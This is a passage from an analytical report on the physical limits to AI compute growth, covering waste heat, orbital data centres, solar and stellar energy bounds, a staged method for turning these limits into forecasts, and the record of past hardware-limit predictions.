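| 20 TW (all present use) | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 100 TW | 0.2 | 0.06 °C | 0.07 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 1,000 TW | 2.0 | 0.6 °C | 0.7 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 10,000 TW | 20 | 5.8 °C | 6.6 °C | 15 °C |

Waste heat is now negligible compared with the 2.7 watts per square metre that greenhouse gases add. But limiting warming from waste heat to 1 °C would cap non-solar power at 700 to 1,700 TW, only five or six doublings above present energy use.

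Hein and Rudelle allow much more. They assume the economy stops growing at 7 °C of total warming, of which greenhouse gases cause at least 2. The other 5 °C correspond to about 7,600 TW of energy use. With economic growth of 2% a year, they expect the world to reach this limit in 2464. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach it in less than nine years.

Solar power can also add heat to the planet, although Hein and Rudelle treat it as if it adds none. Balbi and Lingam note that panels are darker than most ground, so they absorb light that the ground would have reflected into space. Pale desert sand reflects perhaps 35% of sunlight and a panel 10%. If the sunlight delivers 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel absorbs up to 50 watts more than the sand did and produces 40 watts of electricity. A solar field on sand could therefore warm the planet about as much as a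 fusion plant with the same output. On darker ground that reflects 15%, the extra heat is only 10 watts per square metre.

Mirrors in space could offset heat from computers by blocking sunlight. Blocking 2% of sunlight would offset about 2,400 TW and require roughly 10 million tonnes of mirrors. Hein and Rudelle's formula gives 3,500 TW because it includes light that the Earth would have reflected anyway.

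### Data centres in orbit

Computers in orbit need no land, and nearly all their heat goes into space. If satellites instead beamed power down to computers on the ground, that energy would become heat on Earth.

In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026), a weak source because it comes from a trading site, puts average computing power at 175 kilowatts per satellite. The licence requires the first satellite by 2033, which Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026) confirms, and the whole constellation by 2040. Musk has promised a first launch in late 2027.

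The complete constellation would have 175 gigawatts of computing power, perhaps five times what AI uses now, or only a little more than two doublings.

Actual hardware is at a much earlier stage. The start-up Starcloud ran a graphics processor on a satellite in late 2025. In October 2026 Google launched a prototype with its own AI chips and made contact with it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit* (2026). SpaceX is more cautious in its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission than Musk is in public. In the filing, SpaceX warns that launching 100 gigawatts a year depends on unproven innovations and that the timetable may be impossible to determine, according to van Berkel's *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

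#### Cooling

In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiation. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds

2 × emissivity × σ × T⁴

watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 and emissivity measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. With an emissivity of 0.9 and a temperature of 300 K, this is about 830 watts. A gigawatt of computing therefore needs 1.2 square kilometres of radiator.

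| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per m² of panel | Panel area per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 W | 1.2 km² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,530 W | 0.65 km² |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 1,910 W | 0.52 km² |

Musk has said that graphics processors can run at 370 K. The radiator would have to be cooler than that, because heat flows only from hot to cold.

Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a more detailed calculation in *Orbital Data Centers*, including the heat that radiators absorb from the Sun and the Earth and the power the spacecraft itself needs. A megawatt of computing then needs 2,500 square metres of radiating surface. That is 2.5 square kilometres per gigawatt, close to the 2.4 square kilometres for the two faces of a radiator at 300 K. The solar panels need at least as much area, with 2.5 square kilometres per gigawatt if they produce 400 watts of electricity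 per square metre, and 5.6 in Turyshev's more cautious design. Cooling therefore adds weight to orbital data centres but does not rule them out.

#### Mass and cost

Musk's target is 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. The table shows the cost of launching a gigawatt at two prices. The first, about $3,400 per kilogram, is the current Falcon 9 price implied by Turyshev's comparison. The second, $200 per kilogram, is what van Berkel expects for Starship, SpaceX's larger rocket.

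| Mass per kilowatt | Mass per gigawatt | Launch at $3,400/kg | Launch at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk) | 10,000 tonnes | $34 billion | $2 billion |
| 34 kg (Turyshev, low) | 34,000 tonnes | $116 billion | $7 billion |
| 59 kg (Turyshev, high) | 59,000 tonnes | $201 billion | $12 billion |

Van Berkel estimates that a gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35–60 billion to build and uses $0.6 billion of electricity a year. About $12–20 billion of the building cost is for computers, which satellites also need, so moving to orbit can save only the other costs.

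Launch at $200 per kilogram would be cheap enough, but the spacecraft must also be cheap to build. Turyshev calculates that for orbit to compete, launch and construction together can cost at most $250–1,000 per kilogram, assuming a spacecraft mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt. A $200 launch would leave $50–800 for construction. A new car costs perhaps $20 per kilogram and an airliner about $1,000. Turyshev's limit leaves out communications, operations and satellites' short lifespan of about five years. To keep a million satellites in orbit, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year.

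#### The case for and against

Satellites can follow the line between day and night and stay in almost constant sunlight. Google says a solar panel in such an orbit can generate up to eight times as much power as one on the ground, and the ratio is 6.8 for a sunny site that receives 200 watts per square metre. Satellites also avoid the long wait for a grid connection.

Lighter designs may be possible. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* describes a radiator of about 5 kilograms for 2 kilowatts of heat. That is 2.5 kilograms per kilowatt, while Turyshev's figures imply 5 to 25. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading chips across the back of the solar panels so that the panels also serve as the radiator. Neither design has flown at scale.

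Running finished AI models suits satellites because one satellite can answer a request without the others. Training is harder. Van Berkel finds that training on 8,000 satellites joined by 100-gigabit laser links would be a hundred to a thousand times slower than on the ground, assuming batches of about a million tokens. Traffic between satellites falls in proportion as batches grow, and DeepSeek has already used batches of 63 million tokens. Google also envisions links 100 times faster. By van Berkel's formula, with either change alone, a cube-shaped formation would need four to six times the capacity it had, while both together would remove the bottleneck. Operators would still have to keep thousands of satellites a few hundred metres apart and aim tens of thousands of laser beams.

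Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave aluminium oxide particles. In a simulation that van Berkel cites, 10,000 tonnes of these particles a year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C. Even if the satellites met Musk's target mass, replacing a fifth of a 175-gigawatt constellation every year would mean burning up 350,000 tonnes of satellites annually.

Orbital power near Earth is also limited. SpaceX's licence covers altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres. A solid ring of Sun-facing panels filling that band above the line between day and night would cover 22 million square kilometres and supply about 9,200 TW. Real satellites need gaps between them, so they could supply only a small part of this.

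### The whole Sun

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. The table shows how many times the present 20 TW would have to double to match each energy supply. It also shows how long those doublings would take at 2.3% growth a year, which is close to the historical rate, and at Binder's 16 days per doubling, if that pace could continue.

| Energy supply | Power | Doublings | At 2.3% a year | At 16 days per doubling |
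|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and Rudelle's upper limit for renewables | 114 TW | 2.5 | 80 years | 40 days |
| Solar panels on a tenth of the land | 600 TW | 4.9 | 150 years | 11 weeks |
| Solid ring of satellites | 9,200 TW | 8.8 | 270 years | 20 weeks |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 TW | 13.1 | 390 years | 7 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 TW | 44.1 | 1,330 years | 1.9 years |

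Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, gets nearly the same times for the last two rows, just over 400 and 1,300 years. He uses them to show that such growth cannot continue, not as a forecast. If the world's energy use doubled every year, it would reach the Sun's whole output in 2070.

Collecting that much power would require a swarm of satellites around the Sun. Waste heat would determine the swarm's size, because all the energy has to leave through its outer surface. At 300 K and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre of that surface radiates 413 watts, so the swarm would need a radius of 1.8 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

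The swarm could run out of matter before it runs out of sunlight. If it turned 30% of the Sun's output into power for computers, at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, it would weigh 4.6 × 10^24 kilograms, about three-quarters as much as the Earth. A film as light as Binder's, at 100 grams per square metre, would weigh slightly more than the Moon, not counting the computers.

### Where exponential growth has to end

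More energy than the Sun supplies has to come from other stars, and nothing can reach them faster than light. In a time t, an expanding civilisation can reach at most a ball of radius ct, with a volume of

(4/3)π(ct)³

If stars are spread evenly, the energy within reach grows no faster than the cube of time. An exponential always overtakes a cube eventually.

The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away. If energy use doubled every year and ships left only once the Sun's output was fully in use, demand would reach about 19 times that output by the time they arrived, even at light speed. Proxima and its two companions together emit only about twice as much as the Sun, so energy use could not have kept doubling every year until then.

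In a more generous case, ships leave today in every direction at the speed of light. Stars in this part of the galaxy emit roughly 0.002 times the Sun's output per cubic light-year, so after t years the ships have reached stars with a combined output of about 0.0084 × t³ Suns. Demand starts at 20 TW and doubles every year, so by then it is 2^(t − 44.1) Suns.

| Years from now | Demand (Suns) | Within reach (Suns) |
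|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.9 | 720 |
| 50 | 60 | 1,050 |
| 54 | 960 | 1,320 |
| 55 | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| 60 | 61,000 | 1,800 |

Demand overtakes the bound after about 54 and a half years, in 2081. If the estimate of starlight were too low by a factor of ten, the date would be less than four years later. Slower ships would change the date more. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth of the volume, and demand would overtake the bound in year 45, within a year of using up the Sun's output.

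Slow exponential growth also reaches the bound eventually. Murphy finds that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would pass the Sun's output and then, 1,100 years later, the output of all the stars in the Milky Way, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

After that, each doubling takes longer than the one before. A sphere's volume doubles when its radius grows by 26%, so a civilisation that has expanded at light speed for 100 years needs another 26 years to double its energy supply, and one that has expanded for 1,000 years needs another 260. Most of the galaxy's stars lie in a disc a few thousand light-years thick. Once the expansion has filled that thickness, the energy within reach grows with the square of time instead of the cube, and each doubling requires a 41% larger radius.

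## How to combine the limits into a forecast

At today's growth rates, some physical limits on compute are centuries away and others could matter within a decade. A forecast has to be made in stages, because each factor in the growth identity stops rising at a different time.

### The procedure

1. Choose the quantity. It can be the world's total AI compute, the compute in the largest training run, or the compute a dollar buys.
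2. Write it as a product of factors and measure how fast each one grows.
3. Find each factor's headroom, which is its ceiling divided by its present value.
4. Divide headroom by growth, both in orders of magnitude, to get the years left. The factor with the fewest years left stops first.
5. From that date, set the factor's growth to zero and give the factors that can still grow their own rate limits.
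6. Go back to step 4 with the remaining factors.

Chips and electricity need separate calculations. At each date, the lower of the two results is the forecast.

The headroom must be for one of the factors multiplied in the growth identity. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, for instance, cites a 2021 estimate that engineers could still raise transistor density 20- to 100-fold. Density is not one of those factors, so this gain counts only as far as it improves energy efficiency or lets factories produce more chips.

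Step 5 makes growth stop suddenly, while real technologies usually slow down first. A logistic curve is a common way to model this. A quantity x with a ceiling K then grows at

dx/dt = g × x × (1 − x/K)

At a tenth of the ceiling, x still grows at 90% of its original rate, so nearly all the slowing comes in the last factor of ten. Growth could also slow much earlier, for example if its rate is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling.

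The choice of slowdown curve greatly affects the forecast dates. For example, chip efficiency might have 200-fold headroom and an initial doubling time of 2.7 years. If growth continues at that rate and then stops suddenly, efficiency reaches the ceiling after 21 years. On a logistic curve, it reaches half the ceiling in that time. If growth slows in proportion to the remaining orders of magnitude, efficiency rises less than 30-fold in 21 years and takes 42 years to reach half the ceiling.

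### Forethought's headroom estimate

Forethought applies step 3 to effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. It estimates about 12 orders of magnitude of headroom for software, 6 for chip technology and 5 for chip production on Earth. Using all of the Sun's energy would add 9 more.

The chip figure comes from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Today's chips reach about 10^13, so they have room to improve by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

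The figure for present chips matches 4-bit arithmetic, while the count of erasures is for 8-bit. The mismatch makes little difference, because NVIDIA's Rubin performs 7.6 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule, which leaves 6.6 orders of magnitude of headroom.

The ten erasures matter much more. Ho and colleagues' most favourable case has 30 transistor switches in a 4-bit operation, which corresponds to about 120 for 8 bits. Each switch in ordinary logic must also use about 90 times the Landauer energy to limit thermal noise to one error a year. Together these reduce the ceiling to 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP per joule and the headroom to 3.6 orders of magnitude, before counting wires. Reaching six orders of magnitude would take a machine that erases almost none of its intermediate results and recovers most of its signal energy. That machine would already be largely reversible, but Forethought treats reversible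 computing as an extra beyond the six.

For production, Forethought multiplies a hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold rise in energy supply from solar power on Earth, which gives 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude. But 3,000 times the world's present electricity is 10,500 TW, and solar panels producing 40 watts per square metre would have to cover 1.75 times the Earth's land area to supply it. Panels on a tenth of the land would supply 600 TW, about 170 times present electricity.

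Part of the rise in AI's share has also happened already. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts AI data-centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. At full power, those data centres would use 0.86% of the world's average electricity output. That share would have to grow only 35-fold to reach 30%, the top of Forethought's range.

| Source of growth | Forethought (orders of magnitude) | With the corrections above |
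|---|---|---|
| Chip technology, present methods | 2 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Chip technology, up to the Landauer limit | 6 | 3.6 for ordinary logic |
| Production on Earth | 5 | 3.8 |
| Production with the whole Sun | 9 more | 11 more |

The last two rows add up to about 15 orders of magnitude instead of 14. The total changes little because the Sun's output is well known, and a lower estimate for the Earth leaves more of the rise to space. (The last figure assumes that panels convert a fifth of the sunlight and that AI gets 30% of the power.)

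The software figure is much less certain than the others because no physical limit like Landauer's supports it. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. If an AI system needed 10^29 FLOP to reach similar abilities, software could improve by five orders of magnitude before it matched the brain's efficiency. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for better data and better algorithms than the brain's, and takes the middle of the resulting range.

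Forethought then adds the headrooms. Better software alone could raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, software and chip technology together by 18, and all three sources by 23 on Earth or 32 using the Sun's entire energy output. The calculation stops at step 3, so it doesn't estimate when these gains would be reached.

### Ceilings in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters who want dates for AI milestones have mostly put economic limits on compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, estimated when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's method combines three trends: more efficient algorithms, cheaper computing and greater willingness to spend. Cotra modelled each as a logistic curve. In the model, computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years before levelling off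 at an assumed ceiling, and spending on the largest training run grows only 3% a year once it reaches about $200 billion.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a more detailed model, also at Open Philanthropy. It uses a growth identity for the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Spending on this run is the world's total spending on AI computing multiplied by the fraction that goes to the run. In a simple version of the model, effective compute initially grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, partly because the fraction rises. Once the fraction reaches its cap, growth falls to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. In Davidson's example of an increase of four orders of magnitude, the rising fraction supplies one, and the other three take about eight years. This calculation follows steps 4 to 6 of the procedure but uses an economic share instead of a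 physical one.

Davidson says the fraction would roughly triple each year, but the continuous rate he gives, 0.72, would only double it. The total of 0.7 orders of magnitude fits doubling better.

Davidson also caps the cost of the largest run at about 1% of world output, and research spending on hardware at another 1%. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research spending brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. That relationship cannot continue for long if electricity prices stay the same. An H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, so even free chips would make computing only 11 times cheaper. Free chips combined with a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would make it 2,200 times cheaper, which is 11 doublings of FLOP per dollar. At Davidson's estimated rate, FLOP per dollar would reach that ceiling after cumulative research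 spending had doubled little more than twice.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on how AI speeds up software research. It allows for slower growth in compute as developers run into limits on chip production, investment and energy, but leaves out the automation of chip design, chip factories and the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, adjusts for these omissions by judgement. He raises the chance that superintelligence follows within three years of fully automated coding from the model's 43% to 60%, in large part because faster hardware production could help if software progress alone falls short.

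### A worked forecast

This example forecasts the world's total AI compute from the start of 2026, when AI had about 30 gigawatts of power. It assumes that utilisation stays constant and that AI's power use doubles every year, as the power of leading clusters has done, until AI reaches 30% of the electricity supply. Efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, up to a total of 200-fold, and the electricity supply grows 3% a year, up to 600 TW.

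| Factor | Growth per year | Headroom | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of electricity | 2.0× | 35× | 5 |
| FLOP per joule | 1.34× | 200× | 18 |
| Electricity supply | 1.03× | 170× | 174 |

AI's share runs out first, in early 2031. Until then compute grows 2.7-fold a year and doubles every eight and a half months. (The calculation ignores the growth of total supply before 2031, which would postpone the date by about three months.)

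After 2031, AI's power use can grow only as fast as the electricity supply. If supply keeps growing 3% a year, compute growth slows to 1.38-fold a year, and compute doubles every 26 months. Nearly all of that growth comes from efficiency, which reaches its ceiling in 2044. After that, compute grows 3% a year and takes 23 years to double.

A fully automated economy could expand its energy supply much faster. Binder's estimates range from about one doubling a year with present production methods to one every two weeks with equipment designed for speed. The next table shows the world's AI compute as a multiple of its level at the start of 2026, if growth in electricity supply switches to each of these rates in 2031.

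| Start of | Supply grows 3% a year | Supply doubles every year | Supply doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 2035 | 550 | 7,100 | 84,000 |
| 2040 | 2,700 | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| 2050 | 12,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

With yearly doublings, compute keeps growing 2.7-fold a year until mid-2038, when solar panels cover a tenth of the land. With two-week doublings, supply reaches the same ceiling by mid-2031. The two columns are equal from mid-2038 on, since only efficiency can still improve and it improves at the same pace in both.

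Both fast cases start too suddenly, since in one of Binder's estimates the first doubling of energy production alone takes 4.3 years.

The size of the ceiling matters less than one might expect when growth is fast. The table below shows how long supply would take to rise by different amounts.

| Rise in supply | Doublings | At 3% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
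| 170-fold (a tenth of the land) | 7.4 | 174 years | 7.4 years | 15 weeks |
| 3,000-fold (Forethought's energy figure) | 11.6 | 271 years | 11.6 years | 23 weeks |
| 300,000-fold (Forethought's whole production figure) | 18.2 | 427 years | 18.2 years | 36 weeks |

The last row applies if AI's share never rises and new energy supply has to provide all the growth. Adding its 18 years to the five years in which the share rises would count that rise twice, because the 300,000 already includes a hundredfold rise in the share.

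If the estimated ceiling is wrong by a factor of ten, the date supply reaches it shifts by 78 years at 3% annual growth, 3.3 years if supply doubles every year, and less than seven weeks if it doubles every two weeks. At 3%, supply will not come near any of these ceilings this century, so their exact height doesn't affect a forecast for 2050. If supply can double every few weeks, the forecast depends mostly on when that growth begins.

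### Checking the forecast against chip production

The calculation so far assumes that chip makers can supply as many chips as the electricity can run. Doubling AI's power use every year would require 930 gigawatts of new AI hardware between the start of 2026 and the start of 2031.

Europe 2031 builds on work by the chip researcher Dylan Patel and expects about 700 EUV lithography machines to be in use by 2031. If all of them made AI chips, they could produce enough for 780–870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards, which is still less than the worked forecast requires. Other products also need advanced chips, and shortages of fast memory and chip packaging hold back production further.

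Europe 2031 therefore forecasts that growth will slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, when AI would have about 370 gigawatts, or about 11% of today's electricity output. If AI's power use then kept growing 1.25-fold a year, its share would reach 30% around 2036, about five years later than in the worked forecast. In this version, chips are the tighter limit until the second half of the 2030s, when a shortage of electricity becomes the main constraint.

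The forecast starts from the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast of 435 gigawatts by 2030. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) describes how the project built its estimate from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain.

Construction times give another check. Doubling AI's power use during 2030 would require adding 480 gigawatts in that year, equivalent to 320 sites the size of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre. Epoch AI estimates a lead time of four to five years for Hyperion and about two years for a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas, so developers would have to start most of these sites between 2025 and 2028. For forecasts of the next few years, a count of sites under construction is more useful than any physical limit.

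### Headrooms that conflict

Adding the headrooms of several factors is valid only if one design can achieve all of them. Energy efficiency and speed conflict, because a circuit wastes less energy when it switches slowly. Potapov (2026), in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, an unreviewed preprint, points out that the Landauer limit assumes infinitely slow operation. In simple models, erasing a bit in a time t releases at least

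heat = k_B T ln 2 + C/t

where C is a constant that depends on the device. The heat approaches the Landauer limit only as t becomes very long.

The more slowly chips run, the more silicon it takes to do the same work. Suppose efficiency rises by six orders of magnitude and power supply by five, as in Forethought's estimate, so that the world performs 10^11 times as many operations. At the H100's 86 watts per square centimetre, today's 30 gigawatts correspond to about 35,000 square metres of silicon. If each square centimetre kept its present speed, the world would need 3.5 × 10^15 square metres, about seven times the surface of the Earth. If each square centimetre also became a million times faster, 3,500 square kilometres would be enough. But the efficiency gain depends partly on running chips slowly, so the area needed could be more than seven times the Earth's surface.

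Stacking could fit more silicon into the same space, but factories would still have to make that silicon. The number of wafers they can process limits the gain from efficiency, even though the growth identity does not show this limit.

### Upper bounds and predictions

A physical limit shows only what cannot happen. Europe 2031 uses its limits to check a forecast it has already made. It forecasts 370 gigawatts for 2031, then checks that this is below the limit of 390–430 gigawatts that would apply if half the capacity of EUV machines went to AI. Using the theoretical maximum of 780–870 gigawatts as the forecast would have more than doubled the expected figure.

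The same applies to the two-week doubling time in the worked forecast. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of such growth by 2035 should give the result for that year a 10% weight. They should not average that growth rate with 3% a year, because nobody expects the economy to grow at the average rate.

Forecasters can also trust a low bound too much. If reversible computing became practical, for example, efficiency could keep rising after 2044, and the forecast would need a new efficiency ceiling.

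### Single runs and total compute

The largest training run can grow faster than the world's compute as long as its share of that compute keeps rising. OpenAI's figures imply that 30 gigawatts can run about 27 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, these would perform about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP in 90 days, about 330 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

If the compute used by the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year while the world's total AI compute grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the total doubles every year. Davidson expects that share eventually to reach about 10%. It would do so in about five years, and after that the largest run could grow only 2.5-fold a year. If the fivefold trend instead continued to 2040, the largest run would need more chips than the world would have.

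The opposite mistake is to apply limits on single runs, such as the latency limit, to total compute. Dean avoids both mistakes by calculating the production, distribution and use of compute separately.

### Money, demand and law

A forecaster can run the whole procedure again with money in place of energy:

new compute per year = spending × FLOP/s per dollar

At Van Berkel's estimate of $35–60 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, the 480 gigawatts that the worked forecast adds in 2030 would cost roughly $17–29 trillion. That is between a sixth and almost a third of world output, which is roughly $100 trillion a year. Europe 2031 forecasts slower growth, but even that would cost $12–20 trillion by 2031.

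Epoch AI expects the industry's capital spending to be about $1 trillion in 2027. If that spending doubled every year, it would reach a cap of 5% of world output in a little over two years, in 2029. It would reach a cap of 10% one year later.

*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar date and argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace after about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* is more optimistic and considers exponential growth feasible until the end of the decade. But it also describes social causes, such as a change in investor sentiment, as the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown.

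Investors will keep paying only if customers do. The AI Futures Project puts the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would pass a tenth of today's world output in the first half of 2030 and equal all of it, about $100 trillion, around the end of 2031. Revenue could grow that fast through 2031 only if AI took over much of the economy or made it far larger.

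*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's past spending on compute and the company's forecasts to 2030 to estimate, in a mainly illustrative scenario, how much a slowdown would delay progress. The paper also estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Some AI progress could therefore continue after hardware growth slowed, although researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

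Laws and public opposition are harder to put into a growth identity. A government could restrict the land available for solar power or the electricity that data centres may use, then lift the restriction a few years later. The practical way to include such decisions is to run the forecast with and without them. If the worked forecast capped AI's share of electricity at 5% instead of 30%, the share would stop rising in mid-2028.

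## How forecasts based on physical limits have fared

People have been predicting the end of progress in computer hardware for more than fifty years. Most of these forecasts start from a physical limit and calculate when the current trend will reach it. The physics has mostly been right, but the dates have often been wrong, either because engineers replaced the design that the limit applied to or because the trend changed.

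### Limits that engineers got past

In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead, at the California Institute of Technology, calculated how small a transistor could be. They put the shortest workable channel at about 250 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the shortest then in use. In a shorter one, the insulator under the gate would break down or current would flow even when the transistor was off. Chip makers reached that size in the late 1990s and then went below it, and Intel's 2024 test transistors have gates 6 nanometres long. The size at which these two problems appear depends on the voltage, the insulating material and the shape of the channel, and engineers have changed all three since 1972.

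Industry roadmaps of the early 2000s made a similar mistake about power, predicting that within a few years chips would use more power through leakage current than through switching. Ho and colleagues' figures show that this would have happened with older transistors, but new insulators and fin-shaped channels cut the leakage to almost nothing.

Forecasts about AI models can depend on one design too. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, argued in *The AI Brick Wall* that developers were reaching the limits of their hardware with dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Training one with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and training Grok 4 later took four times as much. Many developers have since switched to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each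 token. SemiAnalysis limited its claim to dense models on the hardware of the time, so the claim could be correct and still a poor guide to how large training runs would become.

### Ceilings too far away to test

In 2004 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that a civilisation in a universe whose expansion is accelerating could only ever process about 10^120 bits of information. They concluded that Moore's law could last 600 years at most. Growth by a factor of 10^120 takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at 18 months each.

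Lev Levitin and Tommaso Toffoli of Boston University made a similar calculation in 2009 using the quantum limit on how fast a system can change its state. According to Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009), they found that a perfect quantum computer could do 10^16 times as many operations per second per unit of energy as the fastest processors of the day. Levitin expected Moore's law to reach this limit in 75 to 80 years.

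A factor of 10^16 is 53 doublings, so Levitin's figure also assumes one doubling about every 18 months. But the same article describes Moore's law as a doubling about every two years, and at that pace the limit would be 106 years away. The forecast date depends on this doubling rate, which is only a record of the chip industry's past progress and not a law of nature like the quantum limit.

In 2009, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called a 75-year forecast for Moore's law extremely optimistic and predicted the law would last no more than 20 years, until 2029. His forecast was closer. Transistor density doubled about every two and a half years from the early 1970s until around 2020, but on imec's roadmap it now doubles about every seven years.

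*Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (Kumar, 2015) likewise claims that its limits apply to any future electronic device, transistor or not. Limits that general tend to be far above the performance of present hardware. They are hard to refute but help little in forecasting the next twenty years.

### A forecast for graphics processors

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI predicted that the performance of graphics processors would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. They found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all past progress, and they assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres. One of them told a reader that Epoch AI had not modelled the Landauer limit separately because most estimates of it gave similar predictions to the size limit.

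The forecast's deadline has not passed, but NVIDIA already rates Rubin just inside the predicted range, at about 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. It rates the earlier H100 at 6.7 × 10^13. If performance kept doubling every four years, as it did between those two chips, it would reach the top of the range in the late 2030s.

The forecast could therefore turn out right and still mislead people about AI, because AI chips now do most of their calculations on numbers with fewer bits. Rubin performs 3.5 × 10^16 operations a second on 4-bit numbers, 35 times the highest level in the forecast. Epoch AI made its prediction conditional on there being no "paradigm-altering technological advances", but using shorter numbers did not require a new kind of transistor.

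The size limit is also doubtful. Product databases usually list a chip's node name as its transistor size, and if the model's data do the same, 0.7 nanometres is the name of a node, not a physical length. Imec plans a node with that name for 2033, with gates 42 nanometres apart, and two more nodes after it.

Other extrapolations may share this weakness. *Investigating how to simulate lattice gauge theories on a quantum computer* (2023) reproduces a chart in which transistors shrink to the size of atoms between 2040 and 2050. Imec expects gates to be 39 nanometres apart in 2038. That distance would have to shrink a hundredfold in twelve years to match the spacing of silicon atoms by 2050.

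### The end of rising clock speeds

Some limits have held, such as the one on processor clock speed. Clock speeds rose about a hundredfold between 1990 and 2003, from 33 megahertz to 3.2 gigahertz, and then almost stopped rising. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz for short periods, but at the old pace they would have reached 11,000 gigahertz by 2026.

Heat stopped them. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

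power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k. The capacitance falls by k, and the frequency can rise by k. If the voltage also falls by k, each transistor uses k² times less power. Since k² times as many transistors fit on the same area, the heat per square centimetre stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. If the voltage stays constant, however, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat per square centimetre rises by k². With k = 1.4 it doubles in every generation and rises 16-fold in four.

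Leakage explains why chip voltages stopped falling better than silicon's band gap does. At room temperature, lowering an ordinary transistor's turn-on voltage by 0.06 volts lets up to ten times as much current leak through it when it is off, and lowering it by 0.3 volts could raise the leakage by as much as 100,000-fold. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) says voltages stopped falling because they had come close to silicon's band-gap energy. That cannot be the whole reason, because the band gap corresponds to about 1.1 volts and chips now run at 0.7.

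Overlooking a real physical limit can make a forecast as wrong as assuming a limit that does not exist. *Parallel Architecture Hardware and General Purpose Operating System Co-design* (2018) dates the heat limit to around 2005, and some manufacturers did not anticipate it. Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz, but the fastest version ran at 3.8 gigahertz.

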